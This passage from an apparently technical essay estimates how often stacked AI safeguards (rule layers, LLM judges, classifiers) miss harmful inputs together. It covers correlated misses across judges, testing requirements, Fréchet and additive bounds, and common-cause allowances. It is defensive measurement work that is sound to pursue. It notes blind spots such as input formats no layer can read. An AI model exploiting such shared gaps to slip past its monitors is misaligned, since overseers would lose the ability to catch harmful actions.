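The two judges with equal miss rates, both Claude models, each missed 59 of the 560 actions. They shared 29 of these misses, while about 6 would be expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed 75 actions (13.4%). It shared 7 misses (1.3% of all actions) with one of these judges, close to the roughly 8 (1.4%) expected under independence. The rule layer therefore caught 52 of that judge's 59 misses, while the other judge caught about half of them, even though the rule layer missed more actions overall.

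To compare such pairs, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

number of equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, g is 10.5%. One such layer would miss 10.5% of the actions and two independent ones would miss 1.1%, so the observed 5.2% corresponds to 1.32 layers. The rule layer and the judge come to 2.06 layers, slightly more than two because they shared fewer misses than independent layers would on average.

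The measure can mislead when the miss rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 1% of inputs and another misses 50%, including all of that 1%. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet the pair scores 1.74 equivalent layers. Yang therefore reports the value for complete overlap next to each result.

The results also depend on whether passing an action to a human for review counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions (1.4%) if its 47 reviews count as catches, and 55 (9.8%) if they count as misses. Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more actions, but it passed 8 of these to a human for review. Its correlations with the other judges were between 0.15 and 0.25 with reviews counted as catches, and at least 0.33 with reviews counted as misses.

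The difference between rules and judges appears under both ways of counting:

| Pair | Equivalent layers, review counted as a catch | Equivalent layers, review counted as a miss | Value for complete overlap, review counted as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and a judge (four pairs) | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

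The judges' misses were correlated even though the judges came from different companies. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on 431 of the actions that a safeguard should block. With reviews counted as misses, its misses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the four original judges, within the range of 0.33 to 0.60 among the original judges themselves. Its correlation with the rule layer was only 0.06.

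Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives far too low an estimate of how often the full stack misses an action. All five original layers missed the same two actions, a joint miss rate of one in 280. Multiplying their individual miss rates, with reviews counted as misses, gives about one in 26,000. The joint rate is only a rough estimate because it is based on two cases, but if the five layers were independent, the chance that they would all miss the same two or more actions would be only about one in 4,000.

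Some of the overlap between judges comes from actions that are hard for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang could not determine how much. The estimates range from 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and whether reviews counted as misses.

A layer with independent misses may still catch little. Yang's outside collection of test cases had only 87 actions to block, and the rule layer missed 52.9% of them. The rules would therefore let through about half of what a judge missed even if their misses were independent. The rule layer and a judge together come to between 1.75 and 2.05 equivalent layers, but they would come to 1.54 to 1.73 even if their misses overlapped completely. With so few actions to block, Yang could not tell whether the rules were still less correlated with the judges than the judges were with each other.

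The rules also did less well on test cases from another research team. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky pieces of shell code, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored only 0.11 to 0.19. After Yang adjusted for difficulty, two of the three rule-judge pairs no longer showed an association, but multiplying miss rates does not adjust for difficulty.

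### Agents, judges and image classifiers

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports a larger experiment, with 18,000 retail and financial missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. A program checked whether each agent had met fixed requirements. The agents were carrying out tasks rather than acting as safeguards, but the results show how often two AI models fail on the same task.

The researchers divided the missions equally between three pairings. In one, both agents were copies of Mistral Small. The first failed on 39.4% of its missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%.

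In the other two pairings, the second agent was either Ministral, a smaller model from the same company, or Gemma, a Google model. The researchers compared the pairings using the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. The ratio equals 1 if failures are independent.

| Second agent | Odds ratio | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Both failed, as a share of all missions |
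|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | about 780 | 90% | 36% |
| Different model, same company | about 130 | 74% | 38% |
| Different model, different company | about 107 | 79% | 33% |

Using a different model lowered the odds ratio considerably, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference. The researchers repeated the comparison in two other workflow designs, where the agents received their tasks separately and never saw each other's output. Using a different model again reduced the association, while choosing one from a different company had no consistent effect.

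If either agent's success had been enough, as in a stack, replacing the second copy of Mistral Small with Ministral would not have helped. Ministral's failures overlapped less with the first agent's, but it failed on 51% of its missions, and the share on which both agents failed rose slightly. The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker or stronger one. In the handoff design, a bad result from the first agent could also cause the second to fail, but this can't explain the overlap between agents that worked separately.

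Studies of AI judges outside safety have found similar overlaps. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 between nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Using a different type of AI model doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The low correlations in Yang's study may therefore depend on the large difference between safeguards that match fixed patterns and those that interpret text.

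Gottschalk and colleagues had already found correlated errors in image classifiers in 2021. They trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs, varying whether the two networks shared their training data, their architecture and the method for setting their initial weights. The correlation between the networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Separate training data lowered it from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, while using a different architecture or method for setting initial weights had almost no effect.

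The networks with separate training data were also less accurate, which cancelled the benefit. Based on the reported averages and the correlation formula, two networks would both be wrong on about 6.5% of letters whether or not they shared training data. For photographs, the joint error rate would rise from about 22% to 26% with separate data. Penalising shared errors during training also reduced accuracy. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

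### What seven joint misses prove

Yang found no significant correlation between the rule layer and any of the original judges. This could be because there is no correlation or because the sample was too small to detect one.

The rule layer and the Claude judge both missed in 7 of 560 tests, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper confidence bound of 2.3% on their joint miss rate. The product of their individual miss rates is 1.4%. Even if those individual rates were known exactly, the true joint miss rate could be about 1.7 times the product.

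An excess of this size corresponds to a miss correlation of about 0.09. This correlation makes little difference when each layer misses more than 10% of inputs, but if two layers each missed one input in 1,000, it would make their joint miss rate about 90 times the product of their individual miss rates. A result that looks close to independence in Yang's data therefore offers little support for a product bound at low miss rates.

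The test could also easily fail to detect a real excess of joint misses. With these miss rates, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects independence only if there are at least 13 joint misses. If the true joint miss rate were 1.5 times the product of the two layers' miss rates, the layers would share about 12 misses on average, and the test would fail to detect the dependence more than half the time.

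To look for positive evidence of independence, Yang used an equivalence test, which passes only if the data show that any dependence is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. For the main limit, the confidence interval for the odds ratio had to fall between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed. For three of them, the sample was so small that the interval would have been too wide even if the estimated odds ratio had been exactly 1.

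Only the upper end of the interval matters for a stack, because it is harmless for layers to share fewer misses than independent layers would. With reviews counted as catches, the upper ends were 1.35 and 1.79 for two pairs, 2.32 for a third, and 10.02 for the rule layer with GPT-5.5. The first two pairs would have met a one-sided limit of 2, before any correction for testing four pairs. Yang had not planned such a test, and when both miss rates are low, an odds ratio near 2 would still allow almost twice as many joint misses as multiplying the two rates would give.

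All four pairs passed a looser test that required a correlation below 0.30. Yang had also included a pair of judges to check whether this limit was strict enough, and that pair passed despite an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang concluded that the study had detected no dependence between the rules and the judges but had not established independence.

### How many tests would establish independence?

Suppose a tester knows the miss rates p₁ and p₂ of two layers and wants to show that their joint miss rate is at most c times the product p₁p₂. Here c is the same factor as in Mobileye's condition of approximate independence. The tester needs joint tests, in which both layers judge the same input. After n joint tests without a joint miss, the upper confidence bound on the joint miss rate is about ln(1/α)/n. This is no higher than c·p₁p₂ if

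n ≥ ln(1/α) / (c·p₁p₂).

For two layers that only allow or block inputs, a joint test is also a test of the whole stack, because an input that both layers miss gets through. Justifying the multiplication of their miss rates therefore takes the same number of tests as showing directly that the stack fails at a rate of at most c·p₁p₂. Once the tests justify the multiplication, they have already established the end-to-end bound, so the multiplication is unnecessary.

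The table shows the numbers for two layers that each miss one harmful input in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The product of their miss rates is one in a million.

| Allowed factor c | End-to-end failure rate to rule out | Joint tests needed without a joint miss | Chance of no joint miss if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 million | 22% |
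| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 74% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 97% |

A looser factor requires fewer joint tests only because the tester accepts a higher failure rate. A strict factor also makes a result with no joint misses unlikely, even when the layers' misses are independent. For c = 2, a tester who wants about an 80% chance of success must plan for about 10 million joint tests and allow up to 12 joint misses. The product argument would have required about 7,400 layer tests without a miss for a target of one in a million.

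The three-layer example has the same problem on a larger scale. Its most cautious product bound, 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, came from 3,000 layer tests. Showing that the stack's failure rate is at most ten times that bound would take about 4.4 million joint tests without a joint miss. If all three layers ran on the same 1,000 inputs and none missed any, the results would not show whether the layers tend to miss the same inputs. The correlation between their misses would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

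Safety engineers recognised this difficulty decades ago in systems built from separately written programs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini argue that directly measuring the dependence between the programs leads back to the problem of testing the whole system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli illustrate how large that problem can be. If a system is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure.

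### Estimating the correlation instead

Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar number by estimating the correlation instead of counting joint misses. Suppose two subsystems each fail with probability p, and the target for the pair is P = p². For small p, the joint failure rate is about p² + ρp, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. To keep that rate within 2P, ρ must be at most about p, which is √P.

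If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N joint tests has a standard error of about 1/√N. In the best case, the estimate is also zero, and its upper confidence limit is z/√N, where z is the number of standard errors that the confidence level requires. The limit is no larger than √P if

N ≈ z²/P.

For 95% confidence, Gottschalk and colleagues use z² = 2.7. A target of one in a million then requires 2.7 million joint tests, close to the 3 million for a whole-stack test with no failures. That z² value is for a one-sided limit, but their formula describes a two-sided interval, for which z² would be 3.8. Using 3.8 would not change the order of magnitude of the number of tests.

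The formula assumes that the estimated correlation is roughly normally distributed, which isn't true when joint misses are rare. Two independent layers that each miss one input in 1,000 share an average of only 2.7 misses among 2.7 million inputs. Under the formula, the tester accepts the pair if they share at most two. If the true joint miss rate is twice the product of their individual rates, the layers share 5.4 misses on average, but the tester still wrongly accepts them 9.4% of the time, almost twice the stated 5%. To keep the error at 5%, the tester needs about 3.15 million joint tests with at most two joint misses. Independent layers would pass that test only 39% of the time.

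The approximation becomes much worse with fewer tests. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 inputs through the same two layers. Each layer misses 100, and no input gets past both. The normal approximation gives an upper limit of about 0.004 on the correlation, which implies a joint miss rate of at most 5 in a million. The exact bound for zero joint misses is 30 in a million, about six times higher, and allows a correlation of up to 0.029. A tester should therefore calculate the bound from the number of joint misses, and use the normal approximation only when there are many.

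### Carrying independence over from higher miss rates

Measuring dependence takes far fewer tests when misses are common. If two layers each miss 10% of inputs, about 1,000 joint tests give a good chance of showing that their joint miss rate is at most twice the product of their individual miss rates. A tester could make misses more common by using weaker versions of the layers or harder inputs, then assume that the result also holds for the finished stack at miss rates of 0.1%.

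This assumes that the ratio of the joint miss rate to the product stays the same as misses become rarer. If the correlation stays the same instead, the ratio rises. A correlation of 0.11 makes the joint miss rate twice the product at miss rates of 10%, but 112 times the product at 0.1%.

A small group of inputs that every layer misses can have an even larger effect. Suppose 0.05% of harmful inputs are in a format that neither of two layers can read, and the layers miss other harmful inputs independently. When each layer misses 10% of all harmful inputs, their joint miss rate is only 1.04 times the product of their individual miss rates. A tester would need more than 130,000 joint tests for a 50% chance of detecting this difference. If the developers then fix most of the other misses and bring each layer's miss rate down to 0.1%, the unreadable inputs make up half of each layer's remaining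 misses, and the joint miss rate is 500 times the product.

Yang's package of cloud rules had a mild version of this effect. It lowered the rule layer's miss rate but not the number of misses shared with any judge, so the ratio of the joint miss rate to the product rose by a quarter. On the outside collection, where the new rules made almost all of their difference, the rule layer's correlations with the four judges also all rose, from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.08 and 0.27 with reviews counted as catches.

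More accurate judges can also share a larger part of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how often AI judges chose the worse of two answers. Five smaller models with public weights were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. For the smaller models, that factor would be about 1.4.

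These judges compared answers instead of blocking harmful inputs. Accuracy may not explain the difference in correlation. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, yet their errors still had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the smaller models. Whatever the reason, a tester who measured dependence between the smaller judges and applied the result to the leading ones would have greatly underestimated how dependent the leading ones were.

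Testing on harder inputs can mislead in the same way. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by how confident the networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was 0.23 to 0.45 on the images where they were least confident, and close to 1 where they were most confident. Part of this difference may come from the sorting itself, because two networks that are both very confident usually give the same answer. But a tester who used only the low-confidence images to collect errors faster would have missed the strong dependence on the high-confidence ones.

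A developer might also rely on experience with earlier stacks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If an assessor initially knows nothing about the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a developer has built ten stacks and shown each time that the layers' misses were close to independent. The probability that the next stack's misses are also close to independent would be 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance that they aren't, which already exceeds the 5% error allowance for the whole bound. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation probably optimistic, because the new system may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

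## What can be claimed when nothing is known about dependence?

Showing that layers miss independently takes about as many tests as showing directly that the stack is safe. A tester with only the three layer tests from the example therefore doesn't know how much the layers' misses overlap. The tester can still put an upper bound on the stack's failure rate, because a stack can't fail more often than its best layer misses.

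### The Fréchet bound

The stack fails on an input only if every layer misses it. Each failure of the stack is therefore also a miss by the filter, by the rules and by the classifier, and so

joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ).

Statisticians call this the Fréchet bound. In *SAGE*, a proposed control system for generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) proves it for AI guardrails in one line and uses the product only for layers that miss independently.

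The joint miss rate reaches this limit when every other layer also misses everything the best layer misses, so the other layers add nothing. The same limit follows from the correlation formula. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Their correlation can be at most 0.76, and at that value both events happen with probability 0.2, the smaller of the two. The Fréchet bound amounts to assuming the highest possible correlation, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it.

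The corresponding bound for a chain, in which every part has to work, is often worthless. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* considers four components that each work 75% of the time. If nothing is known about dependence, the chain's guaranteed success rate is zero, because each component might fail on a different 25% of inputs. By contrast, a stack of four layers that each miss 25% of inputs still fails at most 25% of the time.

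### Choosing the smallest confidence bound

The tester knows only an upper confidence bound for each layer's miss rate. If the tester names one layer before testing, that layer's 95% bound is also a 95% bound for the stack. In the example this gives 0.299%. But the chosen layer may do badly. If the tester chose the filter and it misses 5 of its 1,000 inputs, the bound is 1.05%, even if the other two layers stopped everything.

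If the tester waits for the results and then uses the smallest of the three bounds, that bound is more likely than the others to be too low. Suppose each layer misses 0.3% of inputs, and they all miss the same ones, so the stack also fails on 0.3%. As before, at least one layer gets a bound of 0.299% in 14.1% of repetitions. In each of those, the tester would report 0.299%, which is below the true failure rate.

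Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a similar mistake. They picked the best-looking of several candidates and calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of the simulated datasets when no candidate had a real advantage, and in 89% when the differences were large, because the same candidate then almost always looked best.

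Economists face the problem when theory gives them several upper limits on the same quantity and they have to estimate each one from data. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, note that the smallest estimate tends to be much too low. They raise each estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty, then take the minimum. A limit estimated from little data gets a large margin, so it is rarely selected just because its estimate happened to be low.

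The Bonferroni correction also works for a stack. It raises each layer's bound to 0.409%, and the tester can then report the smallest of the three at 95% confidence. Neufeld and colleagues warn that such corrected intervals can still do poorly when the selected candidate is not the best one. In one simulation, the intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall but only 81% of the time in those cases. This matters less for a stack, because the tester is bounding the stack's failure rate, which is the same whichever layer supplies the bound.

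### Adding up clean tests

The 0.409% uses the results of only one layer. When all the tests are clean, the tester can combine their results. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) shows how to do this for any arrangement of software components, without assuming that they fail independently.

For a stack the derivation is short. Let Q be the stack's failure rate. By the Fréchet bound, every layer's miss rate is at least Q, so layer i passes its nᵢ tests with probability at most (1 − Q)^nᵢ. The tester drew a separate sample for each layer, so these probabilities multiply:

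P(no miss in any layer test) ≤ (1 − Q)^(n₁ + … + nₖ).

If Q is so high that the right side is below α, clean results were unlikely. The upper confidence bound is therefore

Q ≤ 1 − α^(1/(n₁ + … + nₖ)) ≈ ln(1/α)/(n₁ + … + nₖ).

The multiplication relies only on the independence of the test samples, which the tester controls. The layers' misses may overlap in any way.

In the example, the three layers have 3,000 clean tests between them, so the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻³, the same as 3,000 clean tests of the whole stack would give. With independent misses, Buehler's method gave 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ from the same data. That bound is much smaller because its denominator contains the product of the test counts rather than their sum.

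No method can give a smaller bound from these results without further information. If all layers miss the same inputs, the chance of clean results is (1 − Q)^3,000, and any smaller bound would be wrong too often. Li's general version of Buehler's method gives the same bound, because its unknowns can include the dependence between components.

The tester can divide the 3,000 tests among the layers in any way without changing the bound. Running 1,000 tests on each layer gives the same bound as running 2,800 on the filter and 100 on each of the others, or all 3,000 on the filter. Clean tests of the whole stack also count toward the total, because a whole-stack test fails with probability Q. Adding 1,000 of them to the 3,000 layer tests lowers the bound to 0.075%. A clean joint test of two of the three layers counts too, since those two miss together at least as often as all three do.

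### The chance of getting clean results

Layer tests and whole-stack tests give the same bound when they are completed without a miss, but this is less likely for layer tests. If each layer independently misses one input in 1,000, the stack would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests, while the layers would have only a 5% chance of completing theirs without a miss.

For the tester to have at least an even chance of clean results, the expected number of misses across all the layer tests can be at most about 0.7. The bound corresponds to three misses, so it will be more than four times the layers' average miss rate, weighted by the number of tests. A tester who relies on clean layer tests and assumes nothing about dependence therefore can't expect to show that a stack is better than its layers.

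This restriction is severe at low failure rates. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean layer tests, compared with 300 for three layers with independent misses. For an even chance that all 3 million tests are clean, the layers' average miss rate would have to be below about one in 4 million, so each layer would typically meet the target on its own.

Testing costs also matter differently than under the product. At the earlier prices, 3,000 clean tests cost 30 euros for the rules and 3,000 euros for the classifier, and either set supports the same bound. But cheap tests help only if the layer rarely fails. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked even on its better collection, and a layer with that miss rate has about a 0.2% chance of passing 100 tests without a miss.

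Layer tests remain useful when nobody can test the whole stack. Bishop and Povyakalo had in mind the British nuclear power stations Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, where the testers had the hardware for only one component of the protection system. Layer tests also help after an update. If a developer replaces the output classifier in the example, the 2,000 clean tests of the filter and the rules still apply, and they bound the new stack's failure rate at 0.15% before anyone has tested the new classifier.

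### Voting and other structures

Many systems fail before all their components do. In a two-out-of-three vote, for example, any two are enough. Engineers call a set of components whose joint failure defeats the system a cut set. Bishop and Povyakalo's general rule is to add up the tests of the components in each cut set and take the smallest total, N_min. After clean tests, the bound is

Q ≤ ln(1/α)/N_min.

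This holds because, whenever the system fails on an input, the components that fail include a whole cut set, so together they have had at least N_min tests. Averaging over all inputs gives n₁p₁ + … + nₖpₖ ≥ N_min × Q. The left side is the expected number of failures in the component tests. If it exceeds ln(1/α), the chance of seeing no failures is below α.

In the worst case, all of the system's failures come from the cut set whose number of tests, N_min, is smallest. A stack has only one cut set, made up of all its layers, so N_min is the total number of tests. In a vote among three components, each pair is a cut set, so N_min doesn't include the tests of the component outside the pair.

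The table gives the 95% bounds that follow from 3,000 clean tests for different structures. The last three rows describe a system that needs component A and at least one of B and C to work. An AI example is a program that passes each input to two classifiers. Harm gets through if the program fails or both classifiers miss it.

| Structure | Tests of each component | Smallest cut-set total | Bound |
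|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of three layers | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Stack of three layers | 100, 100, 2,800 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 100, 100, 2,800 | 200 | 1.5% |
| A and either B or C | 2,500, 250, 250 | 500 | 0.6% |
| A and either B or C | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| A and either B or C | 1,500, 750, 750 | 1,500 | 0.2% |

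For a vote among different components, an even split of the tests is best, but matching 3,000 whole-system tests still takes 4,500 component tests. In the last structure, the best plan gives A as many tests as B and C together, so that neither cut set is weaker than the other. If A alone can protect the system, and B and C can do so only together, the best plan tests only A. For more complicated systems, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) makes the search for the best plan easier by treating the numbers of tests as continuous.

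Under this rule, three identical programs in a vote get a bound of 0.10%, because they always fail on the same inputs and so all 3,000 tests count. Three different programs get a higher bound, 0.15%, because two of them might share failures that the third doesn't have. The different programs' failures may overlap much less, but the bound doesn't account for that, so a higher bound doesn't mean a worse system. Bishop and Povyakalo say they could add a limit on the share of common failures, but that it would be hard to justify without further research. For a stack, the bound is the same whether the layers are different or identical.

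### The scale of real test campaigns

Nuclear engineers ran tests of this kind at Sizewell B, where they subjected the final version of the computer-based protection system to 5,000 simulated demands, meaning situations in which it should shut down the reactor. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the tests were used to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, the level the British regulator recommends. If no failures occur in 5,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure probability per demand is 0.092%, just below the claimed 0.1%.

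For a later reactor design, the EPR, EDF and Areva proposed another 5,000 tests on the real equipment and suggested looking into 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. The Office for Nuclear Regulation insisted in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it expected 50,000. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes EDF's 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the final software for Hinkley Point C. If none fails, the 99% confidence bound on the probability of failure is about one in 11,000.

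Claiming one failure in a million at the same confidence would take 4.6 million tests without a failure, about 90 times as many tests as EDF planned. Reactor protection is also easier to test than an AI safeguard in some respects. Every simulated accident should lead to a shutdown, so failures are relatively easy to recognise. The system also normally returns to the same initial state after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next.

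### Misses, shared inputs and rewritten prompts

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula applies only when testing finds no failures, because they assume that engineers who see a failure will fix the software and restart testing. For a stack, the argument also covers results with misses. Every layer test has at least a probability Q of finding a miss, so the tester can add up the misses and the tests across layers and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound from the totals. One miss in 3,000 layer tests gives a bound of 0.158%.

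Pooling works badly if one layer is much worse than the others. If the filter misses 50 inputs and the other two layers miss none, the pooled bound is about 2.1%. Leaving out the filter would lower it to 0.15%, but this again requires a correction if the tester chooses which layers to leave out after seeing the results. Three layers can form seven different groups, including single layers. If the tester splits the error allowance equally between these groups, the two layers with no misses give a bound of 0.25%.

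Each layer also needs its own test sample. If the tester runs the same 1,000 inputs through all three layers, the second and third checks of each input would add no information if the layers' misses overlapped completely. The 3,000 checks then count as only 1,000 tests, and the bound is 0.299%. Sharing inputs made no difference to Buehler's bound when misses were independent.

Testing every layer on the same inputs has an advantage if the layers can only allow or block, because each input then also tests the whole stack. If three layers each independently miss 1% of inputs, 1,000 shared inputs will almost certainly include none that all three miss, while 3,000 separate layer tests would produce about 30 misses.

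Draws within each sample must be independent too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds for an assessor who allows for correlation between successive test results, but the assessor must state how likely such correlation is.

Some stacks violate the Fréchet bound when the miss rates come from separate tests. The bound requires each layer to treat an input in the stack as it did in its own test, which may not happen if an earlier layer rewrites prompts. The stack could then fail more often than its best layer did alone.

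Mistakes in the tests affect the additive bound less than the product. If a grader overlooks one miss in five, the additive bound rises by a quarter, to 0.125%, while the product for three layers nearly doubles. If the classifier's test set is worthless, the additive bound rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, while Buehler's bound under independence would rise about 2,000-fold.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

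Bishop and Povyakalo acknowledge that their approach may look overly pessimistic, since it assumes that components fail only in the combinations that defeat the system. They reply that such extremes are credible. For example, two components of a voting system might share a fault, and then only tests of those two components provide evidence about how often the fault defeats the system. They also want a worst-case bound, which serves a different purpose from the best estimates engineers calculate for hardware.

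Experiments have found overlaps close to this worst case. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed on every input that made another fail. Jing and colleagues ran two AI reviewers in sequence, and the pair failed on 2.5% of unauthorised requests, compared with a Fréchet estimate of 2.7%.

Other pairs do much better than the worst case. For Yang's rule layer and one of the Claude judges, the Fréchet estimate of 10.5% is eight times the joint miss rate that Yang measured. But to claim a rate below the Fréchet estimate, a tester needs joint results such as Yang's or some other evidence about dependence.

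Srivastava's R-BED procedure, published in November 2026, makes the Fréchet bound the default when the dependence between safeguards is unknown, with the instruction "Use unless independence is demonstrated." Srivastava admits that the ranges are wide. If two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time, both can fail together anywhere from 0 to 10% of the time.

How strict this rule is depends on what counts as a demonstration. Srivastava asks for evidence such as separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure, and treats two controls as possibly correlated unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise. Knight and Leveson's programs had separate code and still failed together. A test of degraded controls measures dependence at high miss rates, which is a poor guide to dependence at low ones. At the failure rates where the product would save the most tests, neither kind of evidence is enough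 to justify using it instead of the Fréchet bound.

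## What do partial knowledge of dependence and some whole-stack tests add?

For the three-layer example, the additive rule gives a bound of 1.0 × 10⁻³ that holds however strongly the layers' misses overlap. The most cautious product bound is 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, but it requires the misses to be independent. A tester who can limit the dependence without ruling it out can claim a bound between these two. The limit can come from a judgement about common causes, a cap on the miss correlation, an expert's stated doubt, or joint tests of some of the layers.

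### An allowance for common causes

A common cause is a single condition that makes several layers miss at once. A service that all three layers rely on might go down, or an attacker might write in a language that none of them can read. Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons for AI safeguards to fail together, and derives a bound that allows for them. It rests on two assumptions:

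- A common cause is present for at most a share γ of harmful inputs.
- When no common cause is present, the layers miss independently, and layer i has a miss rate of at most εᵢ.

The stack's failure rate then satisfies

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × … × εₖ.

In the worst case, every layer misses whenever the common cause is present, which contributes γ to the failure bound. On the remaining 1 − γ of inputs, the layers all miss together at a rate no higher than the product of the εᵢ. Layer tests measure pᵢ, the miss rate over all inputs, rather than εᵢ, the miss rate without the common cause, but εᵢ can't exceed pᵢ/(1 − γ). For small γ, the tester can use the simpler sum γ + p₁ × … × pₖ with practically no error.

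Suppose γ is 10⁻⁵ and each layer misses 1% of the inputs that no common cause affects.

| Layers | Product of miss rates | Bound with γ = 10⁻⁵ | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,900 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 |

The third layer lowers the bound by a factor of ten, but the fourth lowers it by only 9% and the fifth by 0.1%. Eslamimehr concludes that if γ is above the target rate, improving individual layers cannot bring the bound down to the target. Only reducing γ can, for example by using layers that come from different vendors, were trained on different data, and examine different kinds of input.

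More layer tests also soon stop helping. In the three-layer example, the Bonferroni and Buehler bounds differ by a factor of almost 70, but once the tester adds 10⁻⁵ to each, the totals differ by less than 1%. About 190 clean tests per layer would bring the Bonferroni product down to 10⁻⁵, and any number of further layer tests could then at most halve the total.

The allowance also has to cover inputs that are merely hard for every layer. In the earlier example, 1% of harmful inputs were hard, and treating these as the common cause gives a bound of about 1%. This bound is valid, but each layer alone misses only 0.6% of inputs, so the Fréchet bound is tighter.

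### Where a value for γ comes from

Eslamimehr treats γ as something to measure, for example by having a red team attack the safeguards. If a common cause defeats every layer, a whole-stack test on an affected input fails. Ruling out a γ above 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300,000 whole-stack tests without a failure. As with testing for independence, those tests would bound the stack's failure rate directly, so the tester would no longer need the formula. The experiment in Eslamimehr's paper compares ten chatbots on 84 cases each. Even if a whole stack passed 84 tests, the upper bound on γ would be 3.5%.

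Some common causes are easier to measure than a stack's failure rate. For example, a developer can count the harmful inputs in a language that no layer supports, without running the layers or grading any answers. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* uses the term "explicit modelling" for listing such causes one by one. Its example is a pair of pressure sensors that can both fail because solids plug the pipe they share or because someone calibrated both wrongly. Engineers then add a remainder for the causes they haven't listed. For a new kind of safeguard, that remainder may be the largest part of γ, and counting known causes gives no information about it.

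Nuclear regulators have long had to decide what failure rates to accept without enough tests. Britain's regulator, ONR, generally doesn't accept a claim that common-cause failures happen less than once in 100,000 demands, according to its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). This limit is a judgement about the best claim that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, ONR may expect a figure of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and the figure also depends on the nature of the threat. ONR may accept claims of lower failure rates in exceptional cases, if good data accumulate.

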